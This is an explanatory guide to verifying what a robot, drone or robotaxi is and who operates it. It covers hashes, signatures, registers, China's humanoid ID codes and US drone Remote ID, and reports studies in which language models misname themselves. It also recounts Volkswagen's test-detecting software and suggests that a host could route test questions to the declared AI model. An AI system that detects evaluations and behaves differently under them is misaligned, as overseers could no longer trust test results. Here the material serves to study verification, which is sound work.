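# How to verify independently what an AI system in the physical world is and who operates it

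## What has to be verified, and who can check it

Robots, drones and driverless vehicles bring artificial intelligence into streets, hospitals and homes. Verifying such a machine means establishing what it is, what software it runs, who or what is directing it and who is legally responsible for it, using checks that do not rely on claims made by the machine or its owner. The methods come from older fields, including vehicle registration, cryptography, computer security and financial auditing. Different methods verify different facts, and much confusion comes from mistaking a check of one fact for a check of another.

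### An invented case: the hospital robot

In an invented example, a wheeled robot carries medicines and blood samples between a city hospital's pharmacy and its wards, crossing a public pavement between two buildings. The maker designed and built the robot. An integrator, a firm that fits robots to a customer's site, added locked drawers, linked the robot to the hospital's lifts and now installs its updates. The hospital deploys the robot and is the accountable operator, the organisation legally responsible for its use. A hosting company runs the AI model on servers in another city. This model is the trained network that interprets the camera pictures and plans the route, while a smaller program on the robot handles braking. A contractor supplies remote staff who advise on what to do when the software can't determine how to proceed, and who sometimes steer the robot themselves.

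Five organisations stand behind the machine, and a visitor in the corridor sees one name, the hospital's. The robot's label, its screen and its network messages carry five claims between them:

1. Which unit it is: number 17, one particular physical machine.
2. What product type it belongs to: the maker's current hospital design.
3. What software and AI model it runs: a stated release of each.
4. Who or what is directing it now, its controller: at this moment, the software.
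5. Who is accountable for it: the hospital.

Any of these can be true while another is false, even if nobody means to deceive, so confirming a robot's serial number does not establish who is steering it. Suppose a workshop repairs two robots on the same day and puts the outer panels back on the wrong machines. The labels still give the right product type, but a fault that staff log against unit 17 now belongs to unit 23. The unit may be the right one, but the hosting company has moved the hospital to a cheaper AI model without telling anyone. The software and AI model may both be the declared releases, but a contractor's employee is steering the robot while its screen reads "autonomous". The software may be driving, but the hospital's lease ended last month and the integrator is using the robot for demonstrations with the hospital's name still on its side. Or the hospital may be fully accountable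 for the robot, but the integrator ran short of stock and supplied an older product type than the one ordered.

Courts will usually care most about the fifth claim. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin" identification for tying every action of an AI to some human principal, and compare it to the rules that require banks to establish who their customers are. They argue that the law has to find that person before it can decide whether to hold them liable. They are writing about software agents, which can copy themselves and vanish. A hospital robot is easier to identify because it has one body in one place. That helps far less in identifying an AI model on a distant server, which may be planning routes for forty other robots at the same time.

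An AI system's software has several identities. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it, and warn that conflating them produces mismatched solutions. Two deployments of the same trained network have the same model identity, even if they behave very differently. A robot also has an identity as a physical unit and as a product type.

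### What bystanders want to know

Most people who meet a robot in public are not its users. In autumn 2022, researchers sent two motorised trash barrels into Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, with no signs to explain them. Two assistants steered them by joystick from the edge of the seating area. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports on 274 interactions over ten hours and on interviews with 65 individuals or groups. People wanted to know who had put the barrels there and why, who profited, and who would see the footage from the cameras on top. Hardly anyone asked how they worked. One girl asked a stranger, "Whose trashcans are those?", and he didn't know. A man asked passers-by a cruder version of the question and eventually pulled one of the barrels over. People who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse an interview, so the interviews probably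 understate the hostility.

Visitors couldn't check the fourth claim, about control, either. They took the barrel's wobble on uneven paving for a "yes". One praised how well it responded to hand signals, but any response came from an assistant with a joystick.

Designers have begun to answer such questions on the machine itself. Høystad (2026), in *FIT guidelines*, a booklet from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), writes for "incidentally copresent persons", such as people waiting for a bus or sitting in a café when a robot turns up. Four of the eight guidelines concern purpose: the robot's status, route, job and value to the neighbourhood. The other four concern ownership: a legible company name rather than just a logo, a way to contact someone with actual control of the robot, visible signs of human involvement, and a registration or certification mark where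 a real one exists. Scaffolding on a pavement displays a name and a telephone number, and Høystad holds robots to the same standard, adding that if a robot is out at 11 pm, someone should be available to answer then. A printed name does not help bystanders who cannot see it, and *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) found that people with visual impairments need more information than sighted people to feel safe around a mobile robot.

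To test the guidelines, Høystad showed 62 people AI-generated images of robots that did or did not follow them. The compliant robots scored significantly higher on acceptance, and the cues made purpose and ownership clearer. The study did not test whether the displayed owner was the true one, so a compliant robot with the wrong hospital's name on it would presumably have scored just as well.

Brittany Postnikoff, a security researcher, ran into that gap at Incheon airport in South Korea in 2019, as she recounts in Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?* Robots there were scanning boarding passes and taking travellers' photographs. She searched the airport's website to confirm that the robots belonged to the airport and found nothing. She learned from news articles that the airport had deployed them and LG had developed them, but she had no document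 that divided responsibility between the two. She points out that a sticker on the casing proves little about whom a robot reports to, since anyone with some money can have stickers printed.

People nevertheless act on such signs. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a remotely steered robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard, where its synthesised voice asked passers-by to let it in. Lone passers-by admitted the plain robot in 3 of 16 trials, and in 16 of 21 when it carried the branding of a fictional food-delivery company. The numbers are small, and the branded robot also carried a box of cookies and announced a delivery, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the logo. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access, according to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school.

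### Four kinds of check

The one student who asked about card access wanted authentication. The others accepted identification at most. In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between the two.

Identification picks out which machine or organisation a claim is about. Reading "unit 17" off the panel identifies the robot, though the label may be wrong. Authentication tests whether whatever presents an identifier is entitled to it, as when the pharmacy door requires proof that only the real unit 17 can give. Attestation concerns the third claim, and in it protected hardware inside a device signs a report of the software the device has loaded. An audit is broader than these checks, because an outsider examines machines, records and people, often across a whole fleet and over months, and judges whether the claims held throughout.

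Authentication establishes who is on the line, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, but not what that party will do next. A hospital robot that has authenticated itself at the pharmacy door, for example, can still deliver to the wrong ward.

### Hashes, digital signatures and certificates

Most of the technical checks rely on three tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file, from a one-line setting to an AI model of many gigabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

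Suppose the maker publishes the hash of its current software release as a reference value. A technician copies the software from unit 17, calculates its hash and compares it with the reference value. A match shows that the two files are identical. It does not show that the release is safe, or that the robot is running the copied file. The comparison proves nothing unless the technician gets the reference value from somewhere other than the robot.

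A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds two linked numbers, a secret key that never leaves its owner and a public key that anyone may have. For a message m, the signer computes s = Sign(secret key, m). Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, m, s), which returns yes or no. If somebody changes one character of m, Verify returns no, and nobody can produce an s that passes without the secret key. When unit 17 sends the message "drawer 4 opened, 14:05" with a valid signature, the verifier knows that the holder of the matching secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The message may still be false, because a robot with a broken drawer sensor will sign incorrect readings too.

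The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given holder until a given date. The maker might issue one for each robot at the factory, stating for instance that the key belongs to unit 17 of a particular product type. To check the certificate, the verifier needs the issuer's public key, which may come with its own certificate from a higher issuer. The chain ends at a root key that the verifier already trusts, perhaps because it came with the checking software. An issuer can also revoke a certificate early, such as after a theft, so a careful verifier checks the current list of revocations.

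A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's knowledge of what it certifies. The maker knows which key it put into unit 17 but may not know who is leasing the robot this month. If it doesn't, its certificate is poor evidence for the fifth claim, even if the mathematics is sound.

### What makes evidence independent

A signature can make a company's own statement look like outside proof. For example, software agents on the internet can publish an "Agent Card", a file that states what the agent does and what proof of identity it requires. The publisher may sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that it is still self-declared, because no third party vouches for the model's origin or behaviour. The card is a self-report, which here means any statement about identity or control that comes from the machine, its maker or its operator.

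Evidence is independent if the party under examination could not have produced or altered it alone. Financial auditors have long ranked evidence in a similar way. In the United States, the PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

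"Knowledgeable" matters as much as "outside". The hospital is independent of the hosting company, but if it cannot tell one AI model from another, its assurance that the right one is running adds nothing to the host's. How the evidence reaches the checker also matters. Under PCAOB (2025), when a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from elsewhere, the auditor should evaluate whether that information is reliable, which includes understanding its source. In the hospital case, this applies to a steering log that the contractor wrote and the hospital forwarded. The contractor's signature would show that the hospital had not edited the log, but not that the contractor had recorded every takeover. Footage from a camera that belongs to a shop across the pavement might be better evidence of that than the signed log.

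### Who can see or demand what

How much of this a person can use depends on their access. The legal powers of police and regulators differ between countries, and a site owner's rights depend on its contracts, so the division below is only a plausible one for the hospital robot.

| Who checks | Can see unaided | Can ask for or demand | Hardest to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Name, markings, movements; a broadcast identifier, if there is one and a phone can read it | An answer on the printed number, which nobody may be obliged to give | AI model; controller |
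| Police officer | The same, plus registers open to the police | The operator's name; records or the machine itself where the law allows | AI model on a remote server |
| Site owner (the hospital) | Delivery logs, contracts, the robot at rest | Update records, staffing logs and hosting details, as far as contracts grant them | AI model; controller at a given minute |
| Technician | Serial numbers inside the casing, parts, installed software | Diagnostic access, with the owner's or maker's permission | Accountable operator; remote AI model |
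| Regulator | Filings and incident reports from many sites | Documents, tests and inspections at several firms, where statute provides for them | What happened in one corridor, if nobody kept the records |

The hospital's findings about the hosting company can count as independent evidence, because the hospital is an outsider to that company. But when a patient's family asks who was responsible for a wrong delivery, the hospital itself is being examined, so its answer is a self-report.

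No one listed in the table can verify all five claims alone. A nurse who finds the wrong drug in drawer 4 would need a technician to confirm the unit and the product type, the hosting company to say which AI model planned the trip, the contractor to say whether anyone was steering, and the lease to show who was accountable that day. The hosting company and the contractor both have an interest in what they tell her.

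## Why the machine's or the company's own word is not enough

The nurse could also ask the robot. Suppose unit 17 can answer spoken questions, using a language model (an AI model that produces text) to compose its replies. When she asks what it is, it gives the maker's name, the release of the AI model and the name of the hospital. The reply may well be right, but a robot running a substitute model, or one controlled by a contractor's employee, could have given the same reply word for word.

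### Where the answer to "what are you?" comes from

A language model generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time, by calculating from everything written so far what is likely to come next. The calculation uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, but it doesn't list those numbers, compute their hash or compare the hash with a reference value. The model answers a question about its own name the same way it answers one about the capital of Peru, by predicting likely text.

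The training text initially makes some names likelier than others. The millions of web pages used to train a network mention famous chatbots far more often than the network's own name, which may not have existed when people wrote those pages. Developers then train the network further on examples of the answers they want, which can include its name and maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes most wrong answers to developers doing this later training badly, so that the model gives names from the original text instead.

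The operator's instructions come on top of both. The company running the model places them before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and they often begin with a name. If the hospital wants its robots to introduce themselves as "Florence", someone adds one sentence to these instructions.

The language model on a leased hospital robot cannot independently check who deployed it. The hospital's name reaches the model only if someone puts it in the instructions, and it stays there after the lease ends until someone removes it. The model also cannot verify who is sending commands. A message that reads "remote staff: take the left corridor" looks the same whether a contractor's employee, an automatic program or an intruder sent it. Other software on the robot could check a digital signature on the message, but then the signature is the evidence and the model's reply adds nothing.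 Joystick commands may go straight to the wheels without passing through the language model. A different model may plan the route, and if that planner runs on a server in another city, the language model has no more access to it than a nurse does.

### What happens when researchers ask

In an early systematic test, Li and colleagues put 77 questions about identity to 27 language models, all now old, and compared the answers with the developers' documents. Seven of the models (26%) misidentified themselves. To check whether these seven were other companies' products under new labels, the team compared the models' outputs on a common set of questions, counting words and parts of speech. Versions of the same model gave similar counts, while the seven that had misidentified themselves differed from one another. The team concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, false statements that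 a model generates as fluently as true ones, and not signs of copying. That seems fair for outright relabelling. It is less convincing as evidence that a developer did not train its model on a rival's outputs, because such a model could pick up the rival's name and still write differently.

One of the models, Spark from the Chinese company iFlytek, had earlier appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, which iFlytek blamed on overlapping training data. By the time of the test, Spark made no mistakes and answered every question about its identity with the same few sentences naming iFlytek. The correction was presumably honest, but a company that had relabelled someone else's model could have installed the same sentences.

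A year later, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, came to the question by accident. They were studying whether language models favour their own names in word-association tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so strongly on the public website and not at all through the API, the channel that programmers use. The obvious difference was the operator's instructions, which on the website began by naming the model. (The evidence for this is itself a kind of self-report, since the researchers got the wording by asking the models for it.)

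Researchers asked the models four questions about their identity. One was open, and the other three assumed a particular model family, sometimes the wrong one. On the website, with ten trials of each question, GPT-4o always placed itself in the right family. Through the API, with no instructions and twenty trials of each question, it routinely accepted that it was a version of Claude, a competitor's model. The one time it did not, it named an older OpenAI model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash never gave its own model name.

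Reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, did much better. Lehr and colleagues put the same questions to four of them, and the answers named the right family in 314 of 320 trials. Of the other six answers, four showed confusion and two were refusals. But none of the four models gave its exact name. This matters to the hospital because a hosting company that wants to save money may well move a customer to a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model could still name its family correctly, and the hospital couldn't tell from that answer that the model had changed.

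The researchers also tested the effect of a single line of instructions. Through the API, they told GPT-4o either its real identity or that it was a rival model, then had it match the two models' names with words such as "me" and "mine" or "they" and "them". There were 240 queries in each condition. GPT-4o matched its own name with the "me" words, and the name of Google's Gemini with the others, in 98% of items when told the truth and in 6% when told that it was Gemini. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure fell from 81% to 44% in the comparison with GPT and from 77% to 4% in the comparison with Claude.

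The false name also changed the models' judgments. In one experiment, they rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told correctly what it was, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot built on GPT and 4.61 to one built on Gemini. When its instructions called it Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. The differences are small but consistent, so a hospital has reason to check what an AI model's instructions call it before letting it judge competing suppliers.

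The models in that study are no longer current. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), published in August, tested 16 models, most of them newer, under harsher conditions. It used 12 prompts, three of them with pictures, that asked about identity indirectly and were meant to mislead. Each model had ten separate conversations per prompt, with up to three follow-up questions if it evaded. Text-only models got only the nine prompts without pictures, so each model had 90 or 120 conversations. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each conversation and judged whether it contained a false claim of identity, and whether the claim was direct or hedged.

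The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, which rises to 96% if hedged and role-played claims are included. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. The false answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Newer versions had lower rates than older ones from the same developer, with a drop from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6 and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

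These figures do not describe ordinary use, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when someone simply asks them. An AI judge labelled all the conversations, and when the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found it inconsistent about which false claims were direct. They suspect that the models' false claims come from training on other companies' outputs, but call their evidence correlational.

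Progress of this kind is also of limited use to a verifier. A developer can train a model to give its correct name in every conversation, even a misleading one. But an operator who has swapped the model can make the substitute give the same name just as consistently, through training or a line of instructions.

### How much a statement should change a belief

Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for revising a belief after a statement, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% is therefore odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The rule is:

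posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before anyone makes the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how often the statement is made when the claim is true divided by how often it is made when the claim is false. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the statement doesn't change the odds, however confident it sounds.

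Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that its robots run the declared AI model. It asks one of them, and the answer gives the declared name. Say that 98% of genuine systems would give this answer, which is about the rate at which the reasoning models above named the right family. Say also that 95% of substituted systems would give it, because almost anyone who swaps a model on purpose leaves the old name in the instructions. Then:

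posterior odds = 9 × 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 9.28

Odds of 9.28 to 1 are a probability of 9.28/10.28, or about 90.3%. The hospital has gained less than 0.3 of a percentage point.

Asking again does not help, because all the answers come from the same line of instructions. Multiplying by the same ratio ten times would give 92.5%, but that calculation treats the ten answers as independent.

The result depends heavily on the 95%, which is an assumption. The hosting company might instead have moved the hospital to another developer's model by mistake, with no name in the instructions. If only 10% of such substitutes would give the declared family, the likelihood ratio is 9.8 and belief rises to 98.9%. The question is therefore useful for detecting accidental swaps, but it is nearly worthless against anyone with a reason to deceive, who will have made sure the system gives the declared answer.

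A system that fails to give the declared name may still be genuine. On the first set of assumptions, 2% of genuine systems and 5% of substituted ones fail to give it, so the odds that the system is genuine drop from 9 to 9 × 0.02/0.05 = 3.6, and the probability falls to 78%. The hospital should look into it, but the system is still more likely to be the declared model. In Krishna and Jain's test, some genuine models named the wrong company in most conversations.

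A test of the model's outputs against those of a reference copy is harder for the operator to prepare for. If 98% of genuine systems pass it and only 5% of substitutes do, the likelihood ratio is 19.6, and belief that the system is genuine rises from 90% to 99.4%. Genuine systems pass both checks equally often, so this test is stronger evidence only because false ones pass it less often. The pass rate for false systems is therefore the figure to ask about when someone offers a new kind of proof.

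### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Companies can fail in the same way. In the best-known case, Volkswagen, with its Audi and Porsche brands, sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

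The regulators had two self-reports, one from the company and one from the car. Volkswagen employees met them to obtain the certificates that each model year needed. An engineer who later pleaded guilty admitted that at some of those meetings his colleagues claimed the cars complied and hid the software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The cars then produced clean readings in the laboratory. Because the software made non-compliant cars pass just as compliant ones would, the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1, and repeating the test would have added almost no evidence.

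The evidence that mattered came from people who did not depend on Volkswagen or the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens, on the road and in the laboratory. Auto Dealer Today reports that the Volkswagens' emissions on the road were drastically different from those in the laboratory, and that the company learned of the results in March 2014. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, credits this work with raising the questions that led to the official investigation. Volkswagen admitted the device only when the agencies demanded an explanation, in September 2015, a year and a half after it learned of the results.

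On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice, about cars with larger, 3.0-litre engines from model years 2014 to 2016. On 19 November company officials told the agency that all their 3.0-litre diesels in the United States since 2009 had contained such a device, which the EPA calls a "defeat device". The EPA had already announced that its own checks would screen for these devices.

The researchers exposed Volkswagen's software without reading it, though they had not set out to catch the company. They measured the same emissions as the official test, but on the road, where the software could not detect the conditions of a test. Similarly, a hosting company that recognised the hospital's test questions could, in principle, send them to the declared AI model and everything else to a cheaper one.

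### Cruise's account of a crash

Unlike Volkswagen, whose elaborate deception lasted for years, the robotaxi company Cruise got into trouble over information missing from a form. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

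Federal rules required Cruise to send a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, within a day and an update on the tenth day. The form calls for a description of events before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise did not mention the dragging in its reports of 3 and 11 October. It first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted in the order that Cruise had known of the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

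The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call on the morning after the crash, in which Cruise employees gave NHTSA a summary that left out the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video the same day. NHTSA says it found the omission by watching that video, which it had requested.

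The video also came from Cruise, so it was not independent evidence by the standard used here. It worked because a recording is harder to distort than a written account, and because someone at the agency compared the two. If Cruise had cut the video, the comparison would have revealed nothing, and the regulator would have needed a witness or footage from someone else's camera.

An automatic log from the car might have been no better. The car moved off because its detection system had not registered that a person was underneath, so a log of what the software detected might have shown a stop and an ordinary attempt to pull over, without anyone intending to mislead.

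Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injury. People outside the company had no obvious way to tell that those reports were incomplete.

### What self-reports are good for

It is still worth asking the machine or the company, because self-reports take little effort to collect and often nobody else can provide the information. Under the consent order, Cruise had to tell NHTSA every 90 days how many vehicles it had operated in each postal code, how many miles they had driven, whether a safety operator was on hand and what material updates the driving software had received. NHTSA could hardly have gathered all of that with its own staff. Most operators presumably have no reason to lie about such things most of the time, and a filing also reveals honest mistakes, such as two departments submitting different numbers.

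A self-report also gives people a specific claim to test. If Cruise reported that every car in a certain postal code had a safety operator at the wheel, a single dated photograph of an empty driver's seat there would contradict it. The road measurements of Volkswagen's cars were damning because the company's certificates had committed it to a figure. Without that figure, the measurements would have shown only that diesel cars pollute. If the hospital's technician reads that unit 17 runs a particular release, they know which reference value to look for, whereas a statement that it runs "advanced AI" gives them nothing to check.

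The strongest argument for a written and signed declaration is that somebody can be punished if it is false. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to charges that included, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, importing cars by means of false statements that they met the emissions limits. The criminal penalty for all the charges was $2.8 billion. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million for its reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 for providing a false record. It also entered a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the case if the company breaks the terms. Cruise's spoken summary on the morning after the crash had the same omission, but the criminal charge was about the record.

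Legal liability makes a signed statement better evidence. It lowers P(statement if false) in the odds formula, because some companies that would let a chatbot give a false name will not sign a statement that gives one. Suppose the threat of prosecution cuts the share of substituting operators who make the false statement from 95% to 60%, while 98% of honest operators still sign. A signature then raises the hospital's probability that the claim is true from 90% to 93.6%, about thirteen times the gain from asking the robot. A refusal to sign would have a much larger effect, lowering the probability to 31% on the same numbers. But a cautious legal department can also refuse for innocent reasons, and if a fifth of honest companies did so, the probability after a refusal would be 82%.

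But the 60% depends on how likely the signer thinks it is that someone will check. Volkswagen misled the regulators for years despite the threat of severe penalties, presumably because the people involved expected the laboratory test to remain the only one. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to an agency that already had the video. If nobody ever compares declarations with other evidence, the threat weakens and signed statements gradually lose their advantage over spoken ones.

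A company also chooses what to declare when no rule requires disclosure, and robotaxi companies have refused to say how often remote staff intervene. A verifier can sometimes learn more by drafting the declaration than by waiting for one. The hospital's buyers could give the hosting company a single page to be signed by a named officer, stating the AI model, its hash, the robots it serves and the dates. They could add a right to test without notice whether the page is true. If the hosting company accepts the page but strikes out that right, it would still be largely liable for a false statement, but little would deter it from making one.

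## Looking up the machine and its registered operator

A witness to a car crash can give the number plate to the police, who can find the registered keeper without relying on the driver's word. Similar registers now exist for drones and, in China, for humanoid robots. They let a verifier compare the label on a machine with a record kept by someone other than the operator.

A register entry is less independent than it looks, because the owner or maker usually fills in the form and the register's staff may never see the machine. It is still stronger evidence than a sticker, since the owner cannot quietly change it after an accident and may face a penalty for filing a false one.

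### A lookup in five steps

Suppose a robot with the hospital's name on its side knocks over a cyclist between the two buildings and drives on. The cyclist, or a police officer helping her, could proceed as follows:

1. Record the visible marks. Photograph the whole robot and every label, and note the time and place. Dents and stickers help too, because they differ between units of the same product type.
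2. Read any code or broadcast, and write down the identifier itself. A square barcode on the casing may open a web page, but whoever stuck it there chose the page.
3. Query the register at an address obtained independently of the machine, for instance from the regulator's own website.
4. Compare the entry with the machine: product type, maker, year, and whether the register still lists the unit as in service.
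5. Contact the operator in the entry through a separate channel, such as the hospital's published switchboard, and not the number printed on the robot.

The last step works best with an open question. A receptionist who has seen robots in the corridor may say yes to "Is the robot outside the pharmacy yours?", but would find it much harder to guess the right answer to "Where was your unit 17 at 14:05?" If the hospital replies that unit 17 has been in the workshop since Monday, either the label is on the wrong machine or the hospital's records are wrong.

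The third step would fail for this robot in most places because there is no register to query. According to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, the United States has no federal scheme for registering humanoid robots, and the EU's AI Act does not require identifiers for individual robots. European machinery law does require a machine to carry its maker's name and address, its type and any serial number. The cyclist could use these to identify the maker, who may not know which hospital has unit 17.

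### China's code for humanoid robots

In May 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a database that is meant to follow each humanoid robot from development to recycling. A standard published with it gives every robot a code of 29 characters, in the order set out by Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026):

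| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country of origin |
| 3–6 | Maker |
| 7–12 | Product type |
| 13–29 | Serial number of the unit |

The code therefore covers the first two of the five claims, which unit this is and what product type it belongs to. It has no characters for the owner, the current operator, the AI model or the controller. If a shopping centre sells its robot to a school, and the school installs a different AI model, all 29 characters stay the same. This is by design, because the number has to last from manufacture to disposal.

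The Next Web reports that the database behind the code also logs maintenance, work environments, joint wear, battery condition and the history of the software's training. A passer-by would see much less. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a phone scan that shows details such as the maker, product type and production date. Even that scan may not have been available yet, because in June Beijing Daily still described the "ID cards" as something to be introduced in the future.

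According to Global Times (2026), the database covered more than 100 companies, over 200 product types and more than 28,000 robots at its launch. In *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, 周 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Unitree, a large maker, had connected all its machines. But production is growing fast. An MIIT official said in October that China had made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year and would probably pass 100,000 by year's end. The number of coded robots would have to more than triple to match one year's output.

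Reports disagree on whether the code is compulsory. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a rule of "no code, no market access", under which makers must register every robot sold or deployed in China. Guangming Daily notes that only a group standard exists so far, with mandatory standards in preparation. Chinese industry bodies issue group standards, and companies adopt them by agreement. Until a mandatory standard takes effect, a robot without a code may be legal, so a verifier shouldn't treat a missing code as a sign of fraud.

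The scheme is also limited to human-shaped robots that walk on two legs, according to Jiang in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. The hospital's wheeled carrier would fall outside it even in Beijing.

Its rules on repairs are more useful to a verifier than the format of the code. A workshop that replaces a key part needs authorisation, and must then link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. Before recycling a robot, somebody has to erase the stored data and remove all the links. These rules address the mix-up of the two hospital robots that left a workshop with each other's panels, but only if the workshop follows them, and a workshop careless enough to swap the panels might well skip the paperwork too.

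The government has since moved towards binding rules. In August, MIIT opened for comment a draft guide to humanoid standards, which still listed the definition of a unique identifier, the coding rules and the means of recognition as work to be done (周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*). On 2 December the ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards and gave the public until 9 December to object (MIIT, 2026, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*). It was consulting only on whether to start work on them (N1, 2026, *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote*). Each project has 18 months for drafting, so the texts may not be ready until the middle of 2028.

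One of the nine, on ethics, would require a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each robot and define the responsibilities of makers, operators and others, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that three of the makers the standard would bind, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft it. "Tamper-proof" presumably means that nobody can change a robot's identifier, which would not necessarily stop somebody from copying it onto another robot.

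The same proposal would make robots disclose their "identity", meaning only that they are robots, which would be little help to the cyclist. Separate guidelines from the science ministry include markers that Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes as prominent signs that a machine is an intelligent robot. The markers would stop people from mistaking a lifelike machine for a person, but they would be identical on every robot in the country.

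### What an American drone broadcasts

A drone flies too high for anyone to read a label, so regulators have made it transmit one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, requires most drones to broadcast Remote ID, a short radio message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth that a phone nearby can pick up. Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, list what a drone with built-in equipment must send:

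- a serial number from the maker, or a temporary session ID in its place
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the drone
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, the device from which the pilot flies it
- the drone's velocity
- the time of the position measurement
- whether the drone is in an emergency

The control station's position may be the most useful item, because a police officer can walk there and speak to the pilot without knowing anyone's name. An older drone can comply by using an add-on transmitter, which sends the take-off point instead. The pilot may have moved since take-off, but usually not far, because the rules generally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight.

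The message does not include a name, the software, or whether a person or a program is flying the drone. Finding the owner from the serial number requires access to the FAA's registration database, which is generally closed to the public. A neighbour with a phone can therefore find out where the pilot is standing but not who owns the drone. The pilot may also be someone other than the owner, such as a subcontractor using a drone lent by a firm.

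A session ID would change between flights, so a member of the public who noted it on Monday could not use it to recognise the same drone on Friday, but the authorities could still trace it to the registration. In 2024, session IDs were only an option for the future, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Remote ID also works only within radio range, so if nobody near the scene had a receiver running, the police may have no identifier to look up. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, which would have let people look them up from anywhere. It dropped that requirement from the final rule in January 2021, acknowledging that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties.

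### Police access to the drone register

The FAA built Remote ID largely for the police, but GAO found that local forces could hardly use it. The state, local and tribal agencies that GAO contacted knew little about it. One large city department had expected direct access to owners' details once the rule took effect, but did not get it. Officers had to send a drone's identifier to an agent of the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who checked the database and replied, typically within 48 hours. In January 2024 the program had 25 such agents for the whole country, and they also worked on drug smuggling. All seven police agencies that discussed the arrangement with GAO said it would significantly delay a response.

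A two-day wait is tolerable for an insurance claim but too long for an officer watching a drone over a stadium, because most small drones have to land within an hour to change batteries.

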